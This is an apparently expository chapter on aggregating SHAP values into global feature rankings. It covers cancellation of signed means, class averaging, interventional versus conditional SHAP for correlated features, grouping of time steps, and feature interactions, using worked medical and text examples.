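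The effect of output scale on a ranking depends on how much the model's outputs vary. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) compares the summed absolute Shapley values of two features when the output is log odds, a probability or a yes-or-no decision. When the variance is low, log odds and probabilities give the same relative importance, presumably because the curve linking them is nearly straight over a short range. When the variance is high, the results for probabilities instead match those for yes-or-no decisions, as expected when most predictions are close to 0 or 1.

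Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, object to explaining classes one at a time, since only the relative sizes of the probabilities matter. Explaining each class's log-odds separately can also produce intermediate probabilities that don't sum to 1. For example, adding only the log-odds contributions of "feel" to the six base values in the emotion notebook gives probabilities that sum to about 0.85.

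Their alternative, the Shapley composition, gives each feature a set of ratios between the classes. To apply a feature's contribution, one multiplies the current probabilities by these ratios and rescales them to sum to one. In the three-class example, the word's composition is 7.39 to 1 to 1 for sadness, anger and joy, so the word didn't change the odds between anger and joy. Noé and colleagues proved that this is the only way to divide credit among features that keeps the Shapley properties of linearity, symmetry and efficiency when multiplying and rescaling replace addition.

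Each feature's composition has a length, which measures its total effect, and a direction, which shows which classes the feature favours. Noé and colleagues explained a classifier's prediction that one iris flower belonged to the species *versicolor*. The compositions for petal width and petal length had lengths of 1.27 and 1.02, compared with 0.36 and 0.28 for sepal width and sepal length. Petal length moved the prediction towards *versicolor*, but its component for or against another species, *virginica*, was only about 0.01.

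An analyst could average the lengths over a dataset to get one ranking for all the classes, though Noé and colleagues demonstrate the method only on single predictions for flowers and handwritten digits. Their estimation algorithm assumes that features are independent, which is rarely true of words. Plotting six emotions would also require five dimensions, so a reader would have to use bar charts or look at a few comparisons at a time.

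### Why signed averages cancel

The signed mean of feature $j$ over $m$ inputs is

$$\bar\phi_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\phi_{ij}.$$

Averaging a feature's signed SHAP values over a whole dataset often gives zero by construction, even if the feature has a clear direction of effect. This happens in the earlier fever-and-cough model, which has four equally common combinations of symptoms and a base value of 20.

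| Patient | Fever | Cough | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both symptoms | +30 | +30 | 80 |
| Fever only | +10 | −30 | 0 |
| Cough only | −30 | +10 | 0 |
| Neither | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Signed mean | 0 | 0 | |
| Mean absolute value | 20 | 20 | |

Both symptoms raise the score in this model and never lower it, but their signed means are zero.

Part of the reason is local accuracy, which makes the signed means of all features sum to the average prediction minus the average base value. If the background data are the same as the evaluated data, interventional and conditional SHAP both use the average prediction as their base value, so the total is zero.

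Under conditional SHAP, each feature's mean is zero as well. Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, prove this with the law of total expectation. Because $v(S)$ is itself an average over inputs that share the known values, averaging it over all inputs gives the overall average output, whichever features are in $S$:

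$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[v(S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S]\bigr] = \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

Adding a feature to $S$ therefore changes the output by zero on average, which is why Kelen and colleagues call the average of signed contributions pointless. They propose using SHAP to explain the squared prediction error instead, so that the averages measure how much each feature reduces the error.

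The same cancellation occurs feature by feature under interventional SHAP. To explain input $x$ with a single background input $z$, the calculation starts with $z$ and changes its features one at a time to those of $x$. Explaining $z$ with $x$ as the background reverses these steps, so every feature gets the same value with the opposite sign. When the same dataset supplies both the explained inputs and the backgrounds, the average includes each pair in both directions, so every feature's signed mean is exactly zero.

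If the two datasets differ, a signed mean measures the difference between them. Suppose the hospital model's background patients have an average heart rate of 80 and the patients on one ward average 95. At 0.01 per beat, heart rate has a signed mean of +0.15 on that ward. This helps explain why the ward's predicted risks are higher than usual, but the same model would give a negative mean on a ward with an average heart rate below 80.

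With a mask as the baseline, the mean signed contributions need not cancel. The three sentences in the emotion notebook have an average sadness probability of 0.665 and an average base value of 0.143, so the signed contributions to sadness add up to +0.522 per sentence on average. This total depends on the model's output for a row of masks, which is hardly a neutral text.

Pooling by token type also prevents cancellation, because the average covers only texts that contain the word. Similarly, in the earlier hospital example, the rare drug's interventional SHAP values average zero over all patients but +0.49 over those who take it.

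But such averages depend on which texts contain the word. The emotion notebook plots each word's average contribution to joy over its three sentences. "Feel" contributes +0.178 in one and +0.109 in another, so it appears to favour joy, although the model gives all three sentences a joy probability of about 0.001. The notebook recommends using more of the dataset.

### Averaging within a class

A common solution is to average the signed values separately for each class. In the fever-and-cough example, fever then has a mean of +30 for the patient with the high score and −10 for the other three, which shows the direction of its contributions. But for real classifiers, the result depends on how the analyst assigns cases to classes.

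Suppose the hospital model raises an alarm when the predicted risk is high. The table gives the signed mean of the heart-rate channel for 1,000 patients, with the number of patients in brackets.

| | Alarm | No alarm | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deteriorated | +0.20 (180) | −0.15 (20) | +0.165 (200) |
| Did not deteriorate | +0.30 (50) | −0.064 (750) | −0.041 (800) |
| All | +0.222 (230) | −0.066 (770) | 0 (1,000) |

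The right-hand column groups patients by true label. Among patients who deteriorated, heart rate raised the predicted risk by 16.5 percentage points on average, so it tended to push predictions in the right direction. The bottom row groups patients by predicted label, and the individual cells separate errors from correct predictions. Heart rate contributed more to false alarms (+0.30) than to correct alarms (+0.20), a difference that neither of the other groupings shows.

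A feature that the model uses by mistake can look convincing when contributions are grouped by predicted label. Suppose the model learned by chance to raise the risk for monitors with high serial numbers, which are unrelated to the patients' health. In new data, the serial number's mean signed contribution is close to zero both for patients who deteriorate and for those who don't. Among patients with alarms it is positive, because some of them crossed the threshold only because of a high serial number. Selecting high predictions favours positive contributions, as it did in the fraud summary that pooled only flagged histories.

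The sizes of the class averages also depend on the sizes of the classes. When a feature's overall mean is zero, its class totals must cancel, as they do here (200 × 0.165 = 33 and 800 × 0.041 is also about 33). If one transaction in a hundred is fraudulent, every such feature's mean for fraud is 99 times as large in magnitude as its mean for honest transactions. This ratio is the same for important and unimportant features, so it isn't evidence that the model has learned more about fraud.

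With six emotions, a word can have 36 average scores, one for each pairing of an output with a group of sentences. Analysts usually match the two, for example by averaging a word's contributions to the sadness output over sad sentences. The other pairings help explain confusion between classes. If "feeling" raises the fear output in many sad sentences, that may be one reason the model misclassifies sad sentences as fear.

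Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues (2023), in *Class Explanations*, used another approach for a BERT model that assigned speeches in the Swedish parliament to the Social Democrats or the Moderates, the main centre-right party. The model classified about 80 percent of 2,000 held-out speeches correctly. They took the ten strongest words from each correctly classified speech, using LIME scores, which are signed like SHAP values, and sorted the words by sign into two lists. They ranked the words in each list by total score divided by number of occurrences, excluding words found in two or fewer documents.

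Separating the signs before averaging preserves words that favour different parties in different speeches. The Swedish word for "the budget bill" appeared on both lists, but its positive and negative scores could have cancelled out in a signed mean. However, a word with inconsistent, noisy scores can also appear on both lists. Saynova and colleagues kept only correct predictions, so their lists don't cover the model's errors. They note that an analyst can run the same procedure on incorrect predictions to study which patterns are hard to classify.

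The top term for the Moderates was "left-wing government", followed by "poverty alleviation" and "benefits dependency". Moderate politicians presumably use the first term to criticize their opponents. A positive contribution means that the model associates the term with the class, but the speaker's attitude to the subject may be the opposite of what a reader assumes.

Individual word scores are also noisy, according to *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions* (2022), which builds keyword lists for types of web text. The paper repeats both training and explanation to find words with stable scores. A word whose score changes sign between training runs is weak evidence for a claim about a class.

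### Contributions to the true label

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, avoid cancellation by changing the output for each case. They average each feature's contribution to the probability of the true label:

$$\Phi_j = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\bigl[\phi_j(f_y, x)\bigr],$$

where $y$ is the true label of input $x$ and $f_y(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to that label. If the label of "i didnt feel humiliated" is sadness, "humiliated" adds +0.855 to the average. If the label is joy, it adds −0.395.

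Suppose a test is positive for half of all patients, and the model correctly gives a probability of illness of 0.8 after a positive test and 0.2 after a negative one. The base value is 0.5, so the test's SHAP value for illness is +0.3 after a positive result and −0.3 after a negative one, and the signed mean is zero. For the true label, the contribution is +0.3 in the 80 percent of cases where the test result matches the patient's condition and −0.3 in the other 20 percent. The global value is therefore 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.18.

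This number is a share of a particular kind of accuracy. The global values of all the features add up to

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\bigl[f_y(x)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{x'}\mathbb{E}_{y}\bigl[f_y(x')\bigr].$$

The first term is the accuracy of choosing labels at random according to the model's probabilities. In the example, this is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The second term is the accuracy when the model's output comes from an unrelated input $x'$, here 0.50. Their difference is 0.18. Always choosing the more likely label would be right 80 percent of the time, so the values don't divide up accuracy in its usual sense.

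A positive Frye value means that the feature usually moved probability towards the right answer, whichever class that was. It doesn't show which class the feature makes more likely, and the 0.18 would be the same if a positive test indicated health.

The true label is essential to the definition. Marzouk and colleagues cite Frye's work for their global value but average the contributions to a fixed output. These contributions cancel, so their average is zero for every feature under conditional or interventional SHAP when the inputs and their replacements come from the same distribution. Of their results on computing global values quickly, only the one for baseline SHAP is therefore informative.

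In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) tested the link between global SHAP values and accuracy on survey data about drug use. A random forest predicted whether people had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no features, most of them about other drugs. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the original forest's global conditional SHAP values. This supports the interpretation for a small dataset where one can estimate the conditional averages directly.

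With interventional SHAP, a useful feature can get a negative global value. Frye and colleagues give an example that one can think of as disease severity, treatment and death. Suppose half of all patients are severely ill, and 90 percent of the severe cases but only 10 percent of the mild ones receive intensive treatment. The risk of death is 0.3 for mild cases and 0.8 for severe ones, and treatment lowers it by 0.1. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the effect:

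| Feature | Interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | +0.105 | +0.067 |
| Treatment | −0.015 | +0.023 |
| Total | +0.090 | +0.090 |

Under interventional SHAP, treatment lowers the predicted risk of the patients who get it. But these patients are mostly severe cases and die more often, so the contribution usually points away from the actual outcome. Under conditional SHAP, treatment also indicates that the illness is probably severe, which raises the predicted risk. Frye and colleagues also found a large negative value in real data, in a neural network that estimated abalone age from closely related measurements of size and weight. They regard the negative values as misleading because a reader would conclude that the feature harms the model. But the interventional sign is the relevant one for someone who wants to know how the model's formula uses treatment.

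The 2019 paper also applied global values to a sequence model, a recurrent network that detected epileptic seizures in one-second recordings of brain activity. The values for the 178 time steps differed by less than a factor of ten. This is plausible, since each recording is an arbitrary excerpt and no moment in it is systematically more informative than another. A ranking of the time steps would therefore be of little use.

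### Important features without a direction

Even a correct class average may not give a feature a single direction, because some features have none. Both a high and a low body temperature can raise a patient's risk. *φ-Table* proves that importance and direction can come apart completely, using the model

$$f(X_1, X_2) = a\bigl(X_1^2 - \mathbb{E}[X_1^2]\bigr) + cX_2.$$

The two features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and $X_1$ is distributed symmetrically around zero. Because the model is a sum of separate terms, each feature's SHAP value is that feature's term. If both features are normally distributed, with $a = 2$ and $c = 1$, the mean absolute SHAP values are about 1.94 for $X_1$ and 0.80 for $X_2$.

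The paper measures direction by fitting a linear regression to the model's output. The coefficient of $X_1$ is zero because the output rises equally as $X_1$ moves away from zero in either direction, so the two slopes cancel. The coefficient of $X_2$ is $c$. $X_1$ therefore has no overall direction even though it is more important than $X_2$, which has a clear one.

The paper proposes adding this regression to the usual ranking. The analyst selects the top features by mean absolute SHAP value, puts them and the model's outputs on a standard scale, and fits

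$$\tilde z_i = \alpha + \sum_{j \in \text{top } k}\beta_j \tilde x_{ij} + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\tilde z_i$ is the standardized output for case $i$ and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error. The finished table lists each feature's SHAP score beside its coefficient $\beta_j$, standard error, confidence interval and p-value. It also reports fidelity, the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the regression reproduces, and how much the coefficients change when the analyst resamples the cases.

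In 100 repetitions of a simulation with known effects, the regression always gave the right sign to features with a true direction, and it assigned a strong direction to features without one about 7 percent of the time. The rank correlation between SHAP scores and coefficient sizes was only 0.46. About 56 percent of the features selected by SHAP had no clear direction, but the simulation deliberately included symmetric effects and interactions, so this figure doesn't estimate how common such features are in practice.

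Results for random forests on seven real datasets varied widely. These are three of them:

| Dataset | Top features with a clear direction | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | 100% | 0.98 |
| Aerofoil noise | 100% | 0.64 |
| Bike rentals | 64% | 0.40 |

For the power plant, a list of signs is a good summary of the model. For bike rentals, the regression misses most of the variation, and over a third of the top features have confidence intervals that include zero. The fidelity column is necessary for cases like the aerofoil data, where every top feature has a clear direction but the linear fit misses more than a third of the model's behaviour.

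Good fidelity doesn't guarantee stable coefficients. On the California house price data, the regression reproduced 78 percent of the variation, but its coefficients changed more under resampling than on any other dataset. In a separate test with artificial targets, it recovered the correct signs on the California data only 75 percent of the time, compared with 91 to 100 percent on the other six.

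The confidence intervals treat the list of top features as fixed, although the analyst chose it from the data. They also narrow as the analyst explains more cases, so even a very weak trend can count as a clear direction. The size of the coefficient therefore matters, as well as whether its interval excludes zero.

The experiments cover only regression models for tabular data. An analyst could fit the same regression to a classifier's log odds. A channel such as heart rate would have to be summarized first, for example as the average reading and the change over the last few hours, and the direction would then apply to those summaries. A word can be coded as present or absent. With only two values, it can't have a U-shaped effect, as body temperature can. If a word's average direction is unclear, that is probably because its effect is weak, it occurs too rarely, or its effect depends on the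 other words in the text.

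## Correlated features and neighbouring time steps

A patient's heart rate at five o'clock is usually close to the reading at four, so a model can get much the same information from either. When features overlap like this, it is unclear how to divide the credit for a prediction between them, and different versions of SHAP divide it differently. The problem is especially common in sequences, where most time steps are correlated with their neighbours.

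It is easiest to see when the correlation is perfect. Suppose two monitors, $X_1$ and $X_2$, measure the same patient's heart rate and always agree. The readings are on a standard scale, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. One model outputs $2X_1$ and another outputs $X_1 + X_2$, so their predictions are identical for every patient. Their mean absolute SHAP values are not:

| Model | Interventional SHAP ($X_1$, $X_2$) | Conditional SHAP ($X_1$, $X_2$) |
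|---|---|---|
| $2X_1$ | 1.60, 0 | 0.80, 0.80 |
| $X_1 + X_2$ | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.80 |

Under interventional SHAP, a feature's SHAP value in a linear model is its weight times its difference from its mean. A standard normal variable is on average 0.80 away from its mean, which gives the left-hand scores. Under conditional SHAP, the expected output for a patient with a reading of $x$ is 0 when neither monitor is known and $2x$ when either is known, because one reading determines the other. The monitor added first is therefore credited with $2x$ and the other with 0. Each is added first in half the orderings, so each has a SHAP value of $x$.

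Conditional SHAP therefore assigns credit to the second monitor in the model $2X_1$, even though the model doesn't use it. Interventional SHAP avoids this, but it ranks the features differently in two models with indistinguishable predictions.

The correlation doesn't have to be perfect. If the monitors' readings are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, the conditional values for the model $2X_1$ are

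$$\phi_1 = 2x_1 - \rho x_2, \qquad \phi_2 = \rho x_2,$$

and the scores are:

| Correlation | $X_1$ (read by the model) | $X_2$ (not read) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.44 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The interventional scores are 1.60 and 0 in every row.

### Should an unread feature get credit?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that it should not. They treat the model as software whose inputs cause its output. To find out what one input causes, an analyst has to set it by hand and leave the others as they would otherwise have been. Observing a high reading on one monitor gives evidence of a high reading on the other, but setting $X_2$ by hand doesn't change $X_1$, and so doesn't change $2X_1$.

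Interventional SHAP averages over the remaining inputs in this way. Lundberg and Lee had used it as an approximation to the conditional version, but Janzing and colleagues conclude that it is itself the right definition. Their argument relies only on the fact that a program's inputs determine its output, so it needs no assumptions about causes in the patient's body.

Conditional SHAP can credit a feature the model never reads without breaking the Shapley rule that a player who never contributes gets zero. Janzing and colleagues explain that the rule holds for the value function, but not necessarily for the model. Learning $X_2$ changes the expected output, so $X_2$ contributes to the game.

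Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, instead want $v(S)$ to represent the prediction as well as possible when only the features in $S$ are known. The conditional average does this with the smallest expected squared error. Someone who knows only $X_2$ can work out the output of $2X_1$ exactly, but interventional SHAP uses 0 as the expected output, ignoring the information $X_2$ gives about $X_1$.

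Frye and colleagues add that a model's formula can be a poor guide to its behaviour. A third model, $7X_1 - 5X_2$, agrees with the other two on all the data, because it equals $2X_1 + 5(X_1 - X_2)$ and the difference between the monitors is always zero. Its interventional scores are 5.59 and 3.99. Adding larger multiples of the same difference would lengthen both bars without limit, but it would not change any predictions, and the conditional scores would stay at 0.80.

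They showed that this can hide a bias. They trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network gave the same prediction as the original for 98.5 percent of people, but its interventional score for sex was zero, while the conditional SHAP scores were similar for both networks.

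The zero from interventional SHAP is arguably accurate, because the network had stopped responding to the sex column itself. Someone deciding whether to delete the column needs to know this. But the network could still get nearly the same information from other columns, which is what someone investigating discrimination needs to know.

### What the experiments can settle

Both sides also ran experiments, but these can't settle the dispute. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and defined the correct answer as each feature's weight times its distance from the mean. This is the interventional value, so interventional SHAP was bound to do better. Aas and colleagues used the exact conditional values as the correct answer, which favoured their own method in the same way.

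The two versions can be far apart. In one simulation by Aas and colleagues, with ten correlated, skewed features and a model made of decision trees, ordinary KernelSHAP differed from the conditional values by 1.182 on average. Their best method had an error of 0.199. The version of Tree SHAP they tested, meant to account for some of the dependence, had an error of 1.181. In a simpler test with three features and a linear model, KernelSHAP was less accurate than the alternatives once the correlation exceeded 0.05.

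Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that interventional SHAP suits questions about a particular model, while conditional SHAP suits questions about the process that produced the data. They tested one case of each kind of question.

For the model, they used a logistic regression that predicted whether borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and set them to the average one at a time, up to ten. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is exactly the change from setting that feature to its average. Real applicants also usually can't change one feature without changing others correlated with it.

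One experiment used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The genes were ranked by mean absolute SHAP value for a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. The ranking from conditional SHAP found more of the 40 genes than the ranking from interventional SHAP. If the Lasso had picked a correlated gene instead of one of the 40, interventional SHAP would assign zero to the true gene, while conditional SHAP would assign it a share of the credit.

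Chen and colleagues then got a similar improvement without conditional SHAP by replacing the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which also penalizes squared weights. In the two-monitor example, the squared weights add up to 4 in $2X_1$ but only 2 in $X_1 + X_2$, so the penalty favours the model that uses both monitors, and interventional SHAP then credits both. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas estimating the quantities for conditional SHAP took six hours on a laptop. The experiment used real gene data but simulated the drug response with a linear formula, so the results may not carry over to a neural network that reads sequences.

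### The case against both versions

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice a catch-22. Conditional SHAP values depend on which features the analyst includes, even redundant ones. In the earlier example, a patient with fever and cough received 30 points for each symptom. Suppose the hospital's records contain the cough column twice. The prediction stays the same, but conditional SHAP now gives fever 33.3 points and each cough column 13.3, or 26.7 together, so fever ranks above cough instead of tying with it.

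Chen and colleagues found a related effect in a linear model of mortality that didn't use body mass index. When they included body mass index among the players, conditional SHAP gave it credit and lowered the scores of the features the model did use. They point out that this could help an auditor find proxies for a sensitive feature, although an ordinary correlation analysis can do that too.

According to Kumar and colleagues, interventional SHAP has a different defect: it runs the model on combinations of values that never occur. They cite work showing that a discriminatory model can be designed to produce fair outputs on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP creates, so that the explanation doesn't reveal the discrimination.

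Chen and colleagues reply that either defect is acceptable if the version of Shapley values suits the purpose. This seems right for the duplicate column. If the analyst wants to know how much information each column carries, two identical columns should share the credit, and the analyst can remove or merge them beforehand. The reply is less convincing for the artificial inputs, because even someone who only wants to understand the model probably cares about how it behaves on real patients.

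Amoukou and Brunel suggest a minimum standard that both camps could accept. A feature should get no credit if it neither affects the output nor has any statistical connection to the features that do. This standard doesn't settle whether the second monitor should get credit, since it is perfectly correlated with the one the model uses. Credit can also be misplaced for reasons other than correlation, as their model with a switch showed.

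The most workable way to choose a version of SHAP for a global ranking is by the ranking's purpose. An engineer who wants to know which sensors the software depends on should use interventional SHAP, and a doctor who wants to know which measurements carry information about the outcome should prefer conditional SHAP. But conditional SHAP is often impractical for sequences. Even for weighted automata, where interventional SHAP is tractable, Marzouk and colleagues proved that computing exact conditional values is NP-hard when the inputs come from a finite dataset, and at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem when they come from a hidden Markov model.

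Approximations also become difficult when many readings are known. To fill in a hidden five o'clock reading, one of the methods of Aas and colleagues finds patients with similar known readings and gives the most similar ones the greatest weight. This works well with up to about three known readings. With 71 known readings out of 72, hardly any patient will be similar in all of them, so the method needs an assumption about the shape of the distribution, such as that it is jointly normal.

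### Inputs the model has never met

If a patient's heart rate stays near 120 all day, replacing one hourly reading with another patient's 70 gives the model the sequence 120, 70, 120. Replacing it with a baseline of 80 produces a similar drop. No patient's heart behaves like this, and any such jumps in the training data probably came from loose electrodes.

The model $7X_1 - 5X_2$ can be written as $2X_1 + 5(X_1 - X_2)$, where the second term responds strongly to any difference between $X_1$ and $X_2$. If these are now readings from consecutive hours that are always equal, that term has no effect on real predictions, but it accounts for most of the length of the interventional bars.

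Columns calculated from other columns cause the same problem. A hospital model might receive the current heart rate, the rate an hour ago and the change between them. Hiding only the change can produce a record in which the heart rate rose from 80 to 120 but the change is listed as −10. Kumar and colleagues give a similar example with a column that is the product of two others, and object that the model has learned little about such inconsistent inputs.

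Frye and colleagues measured how often these inputs lead to wrong explanations. They simulated 10,000 cases with 20 features each. In 99 percent of the cases, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1 percent, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A tree-based detector found every outlier, and the obvious explanation for each is that its first five features disagree with the rest.

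Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as correct only if those five features had the five largest SHAP values. About a quarter of the interventional explanations were wrong at low noise and two-thirds at the highest noise level, while conditional SHAP made far fewer mistakes. Mixing a case near 0 with a case near 1 creates a new outlier, so the interventional calculation repeatedly triggered the detector being explained.

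The simulated data resemble a steady signal measured 20 times, so the result is relevant to time series. But the model being explained detects broken correlations, which makes it an especially hard case for a method that breaks them. Frye and colleagues also knew the exact conditional distributions, which are unknown for real patients.

Replacing words in a text can also produce unrealistic inputs. Filling gaps with random words from other reviews could turn "the film was dull" into "the soup was quickly". SHAP's text masker avoids this by using mask tokens, but a sentence full of masks is also unusual. An ordinary Shapley calculation hides about half the words on average, so a 20-word sentence typically contains around ten masks. The model's output for such a sentence may be weak evidence of how it processes a complete one.

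Plausible replacements would make the sentences more natural, but they would also split the credit between correlated words again. Suppose a news classifier recognizes stories about Hong Kong only by the word "Kong". If hidden words are masked, "Hong" gets no credit. If a language model fills them in instead, it will nearly always restore "Kong" after "Hong", so "Hong" gets close to half the credit. A bar chart of global word importance would then show two medium-sized bars instead of one long one.

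Another approach is to train a second network to predict the original model's output from partly hidden inputs. Frye and colleagues did this for tables and images, marking hidden features with a special value. They measured the squared error when predicting the full output from the known features:

| Data | Random replacements | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0250 |
| Abalone age | 0.0647 | 0.0200 |
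| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0121 |

Conditional SHAP does best on this measure because it minimizes the error by definition. For text, the second network would have the advantage of having seen many masked sentences in training. However, an analyst would have to train a new network for every model they wanted to explain, and its mistakes would affect the SHAP values.

For time series, *ShapeX* uses a simpler method, filling a removed stretch from the values at its two ends to avoid a sudden jump. When a signal changes slowly, though, the filled values are close to the original ones. If the heart rate is 120 on both sides of a gap, the filled stretch is also close to 120, so hiding the original barely changes the input. The stretch may then get little credit even if the model relies on it heavily.

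The comparison by Papadeas and colleagues showed that unrealistic replacements don't always matter much. But for ResNet on the light curves, the choice between zeros and an average series had a large effect, which also depended on how the test corrupted the data. An analyst can check a particular model by computing the ranking with two replacements and comparing the order of the bars.

### Credit diluted over time steps

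Splitting credit between two monitors halves each bar. With many correlated time steps, an important signal can drop down the ranking altogether.

Suppose each patient's heart rate $Z$ stays constant for ten hours, so that the ten hourly columns $X_1, \dots, X_{10}$ contain the same number. A blood test $W$ is unrelated to heart rate, and both are standardized. One model weights all ten hours equally and outputs $0.2(X_1 + \dots + X_{10}) + 0.5W$. Another uses only the last hour and outputs $2X_{10} + 0.5W$. For these patients, both models output $2Z + 0.5W$, so heart rate has four times the effect of the blood test.

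| Mean absolute SHAP value | Each of hours 1 to 9 | Hour 10 | Blood test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional, model reads all hours | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Interventional, model reads the last hour | 0 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| Conditional, either model | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

The blood test ranks first in two of the three rows. In those rows, someone who kept only the top feature would discard the heart rate and lose most of the information behind the predictions.

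Interventional SHAP splits credit among neighbouring hours only if the model spreads its weight over them, whereas conditional SHAP splits it because the hours are correlated, regardless of which ones the model uses. Switching from one version to the other therefore won't reliably prevent the split.

Bar length also depends on how often the monitor takes a reading. If it recorded every half hour and the model spread the same total weight over 20 columns, each would score 0.08. The heart rate would matter as much as before, but the blood test would score five times as high as any single reading. A bar chart that mixes a densely sampled signal with features measured once therefore understates the signal's importance. The default limit of ten bars could make this worse, because a signal spread over hundreds of steps might not appear at all.

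Correlated words can dilute each other's importance in the same way. If reviewers who call a film "dull" usually also call it "slow" and "tedious", a classifier may learn a moderate weight for each word. Each can then rank below an unrelated word with a somewhat larger weight, even though the three words, which all express boredom, together have the greatest effect on the predictions.

### What grouping repairs and what it hides

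The usual remedy is to treat correlated features as one player. If the ten hourly heart rate readings are grouped, the channel scores 1.60 and ranks above the blood test, which scores 0.40. The channel's score is the same whether the model uses every hour or only the last, and under both versions of SHAP. The two monitors also score 1.60 as a group, even in the model $7X_1 - 5X_2$. When readings are always kept or replaced together, the calculation cannot combine one patient's reading at four o'clock with another patient's at five.

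Scoring the readings as a group also helps when they are not identical. In the model that uses all hours, the group scores 1.52 if the ten readings have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, but 0.50 if they are independent, because high and low readings then partly cancel. The individual interventional bars are 0.16 in both cases, so they don't show this difference.

Correlations between groups remain a problem. Suppose a finger clip also records the patient's pulse once, and its reading always equals the ten heart-rate readings. Under conditional SHAP, the heart-rate monitor gets 10/11 of the shared credit if all 11 readings are separate players, but only half if each device is one player. This happens even in a linear model. Treating the two devices as a single player would avoid the problem, so an analyst should look for correlations between channels as well as within them.

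Aas and colleagues formed their groups from the data. They used a bank's model that predicted mortgage defaults from 28 features, such as the average and maximum of six daily series of account balances and transactions. They measured how consistently each pair of features ranked customers in the same or the opposite order, using Kendall's $\tau$, and turned it into a distance,

$$D_{jk} = 1 - |\tau_{jk}|.$$

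A distance of 0 means that two features rank customers in exactly the same order or in exactly the reverse order. They then merged the closest features step by step into twelve groups and added up the SHAP values in each group. The groups were the same for all customers so that the explanations could be compared. They point out that a group can belong in the top ten even if none of its members does.

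The choice between versions still mattered after grouping. KernelSHAP and the conditional method of Aas and colleagues gave similar values for features almost unrelated to the others, but very different values for the maximum checking-account balance, which was correlated with many others. For one customer, the same group of features raised the predicted risk the most according to the conditional method and lowered it the most according to KernelSHAP. Aas and colleagues trusted the conditional result because of their simulations, but those simulations took conditional values as the truth, so they can't show which method is right here.

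Kim and Park use a measure of dependence that also detects curved relationships, such as one variable being high whenever another is very high or very low. They warn that the resulting groups aren't causal. The measure compares readings taken at the same moment, so it could miss a variable that follows another with a delay, as body temperature might follow an infection marker.

Their results suggest that grouping correlated variables is worthwhile. On the power-equipment data, leaving the variables ungrouped worsened the results more than cutting the timeline into equal pieces. In the planted-pattern test, which suited their method, its overlap with the true patterns was 24.4 percent higher than the best competitor's. The method also ran 3.38 times as fast as *TimeSHAP* on average, partly because fewer players need fewer model runs. None of these results isolates the effect of correlation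 on a global ranking, since they also depend on the number of players and the placement of the segments.

Grouping also removes information that a hospital may need. The two monitors have the same group score in all three models, but the models react very differently if the first monitor fails and reports 0. For a patient with a true reading of 1, the correct output is 2:

| Model | Output after $X_1$ fails |
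|---|---|
| $2X_1$ | 0 |
| $X_1 + X_2$ | 1 |
| $7X_1 - 5X_2$ | −5 |

The interventional scores of the separate monitors would have given some warning of this. They show that $2X_1$ depends entirely on one device and that $7X_1 - 5X_2$ depends strongly on both. The artificial input is useful here because a broken monitor produces the same kind of mismatch that makes interventional SHAP unrealistic in other cases.

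A single bar for ten hours of heart rate likewise doesn't show whether the model depends on the whole history or only the latest reading. This matters to a hospital that wants to raise alarms earlier or take measurements less often. An analyst can keep both kinds of information by ranking the groups and then showing each member's interventional values within its group. Owen values would keep the two levels consistent within each prediction.

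## Words and events that act together

Two features interact when the effect of one on the model's output depends on the other. For example, the word "good" raises the score of a film review but lowers it when it follows "not". Interaction is a property of the model, unlike correlation, which is a property of the data. People easily confuse them because both involve pairs of features.

In the fever-and-cough model, the two symptoms are uncorrelated, but they interact because a fever raises the score only in patients who also have a cough. The model that adds the readings of two heart-rate monitors, $X_1 + X_2$, has no interaction. The readings always agree, but neither changes the effect of the other.

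For features $i$ and $j$, with the features in a set $T$ already known, the size of the interaction is

$$\Delta_{ij}v(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T).$$

This is zero if the two features together add exactly the sum of what each adds alone. For fever and cough, it is 80 − 40 − 40 + 20 = 20.

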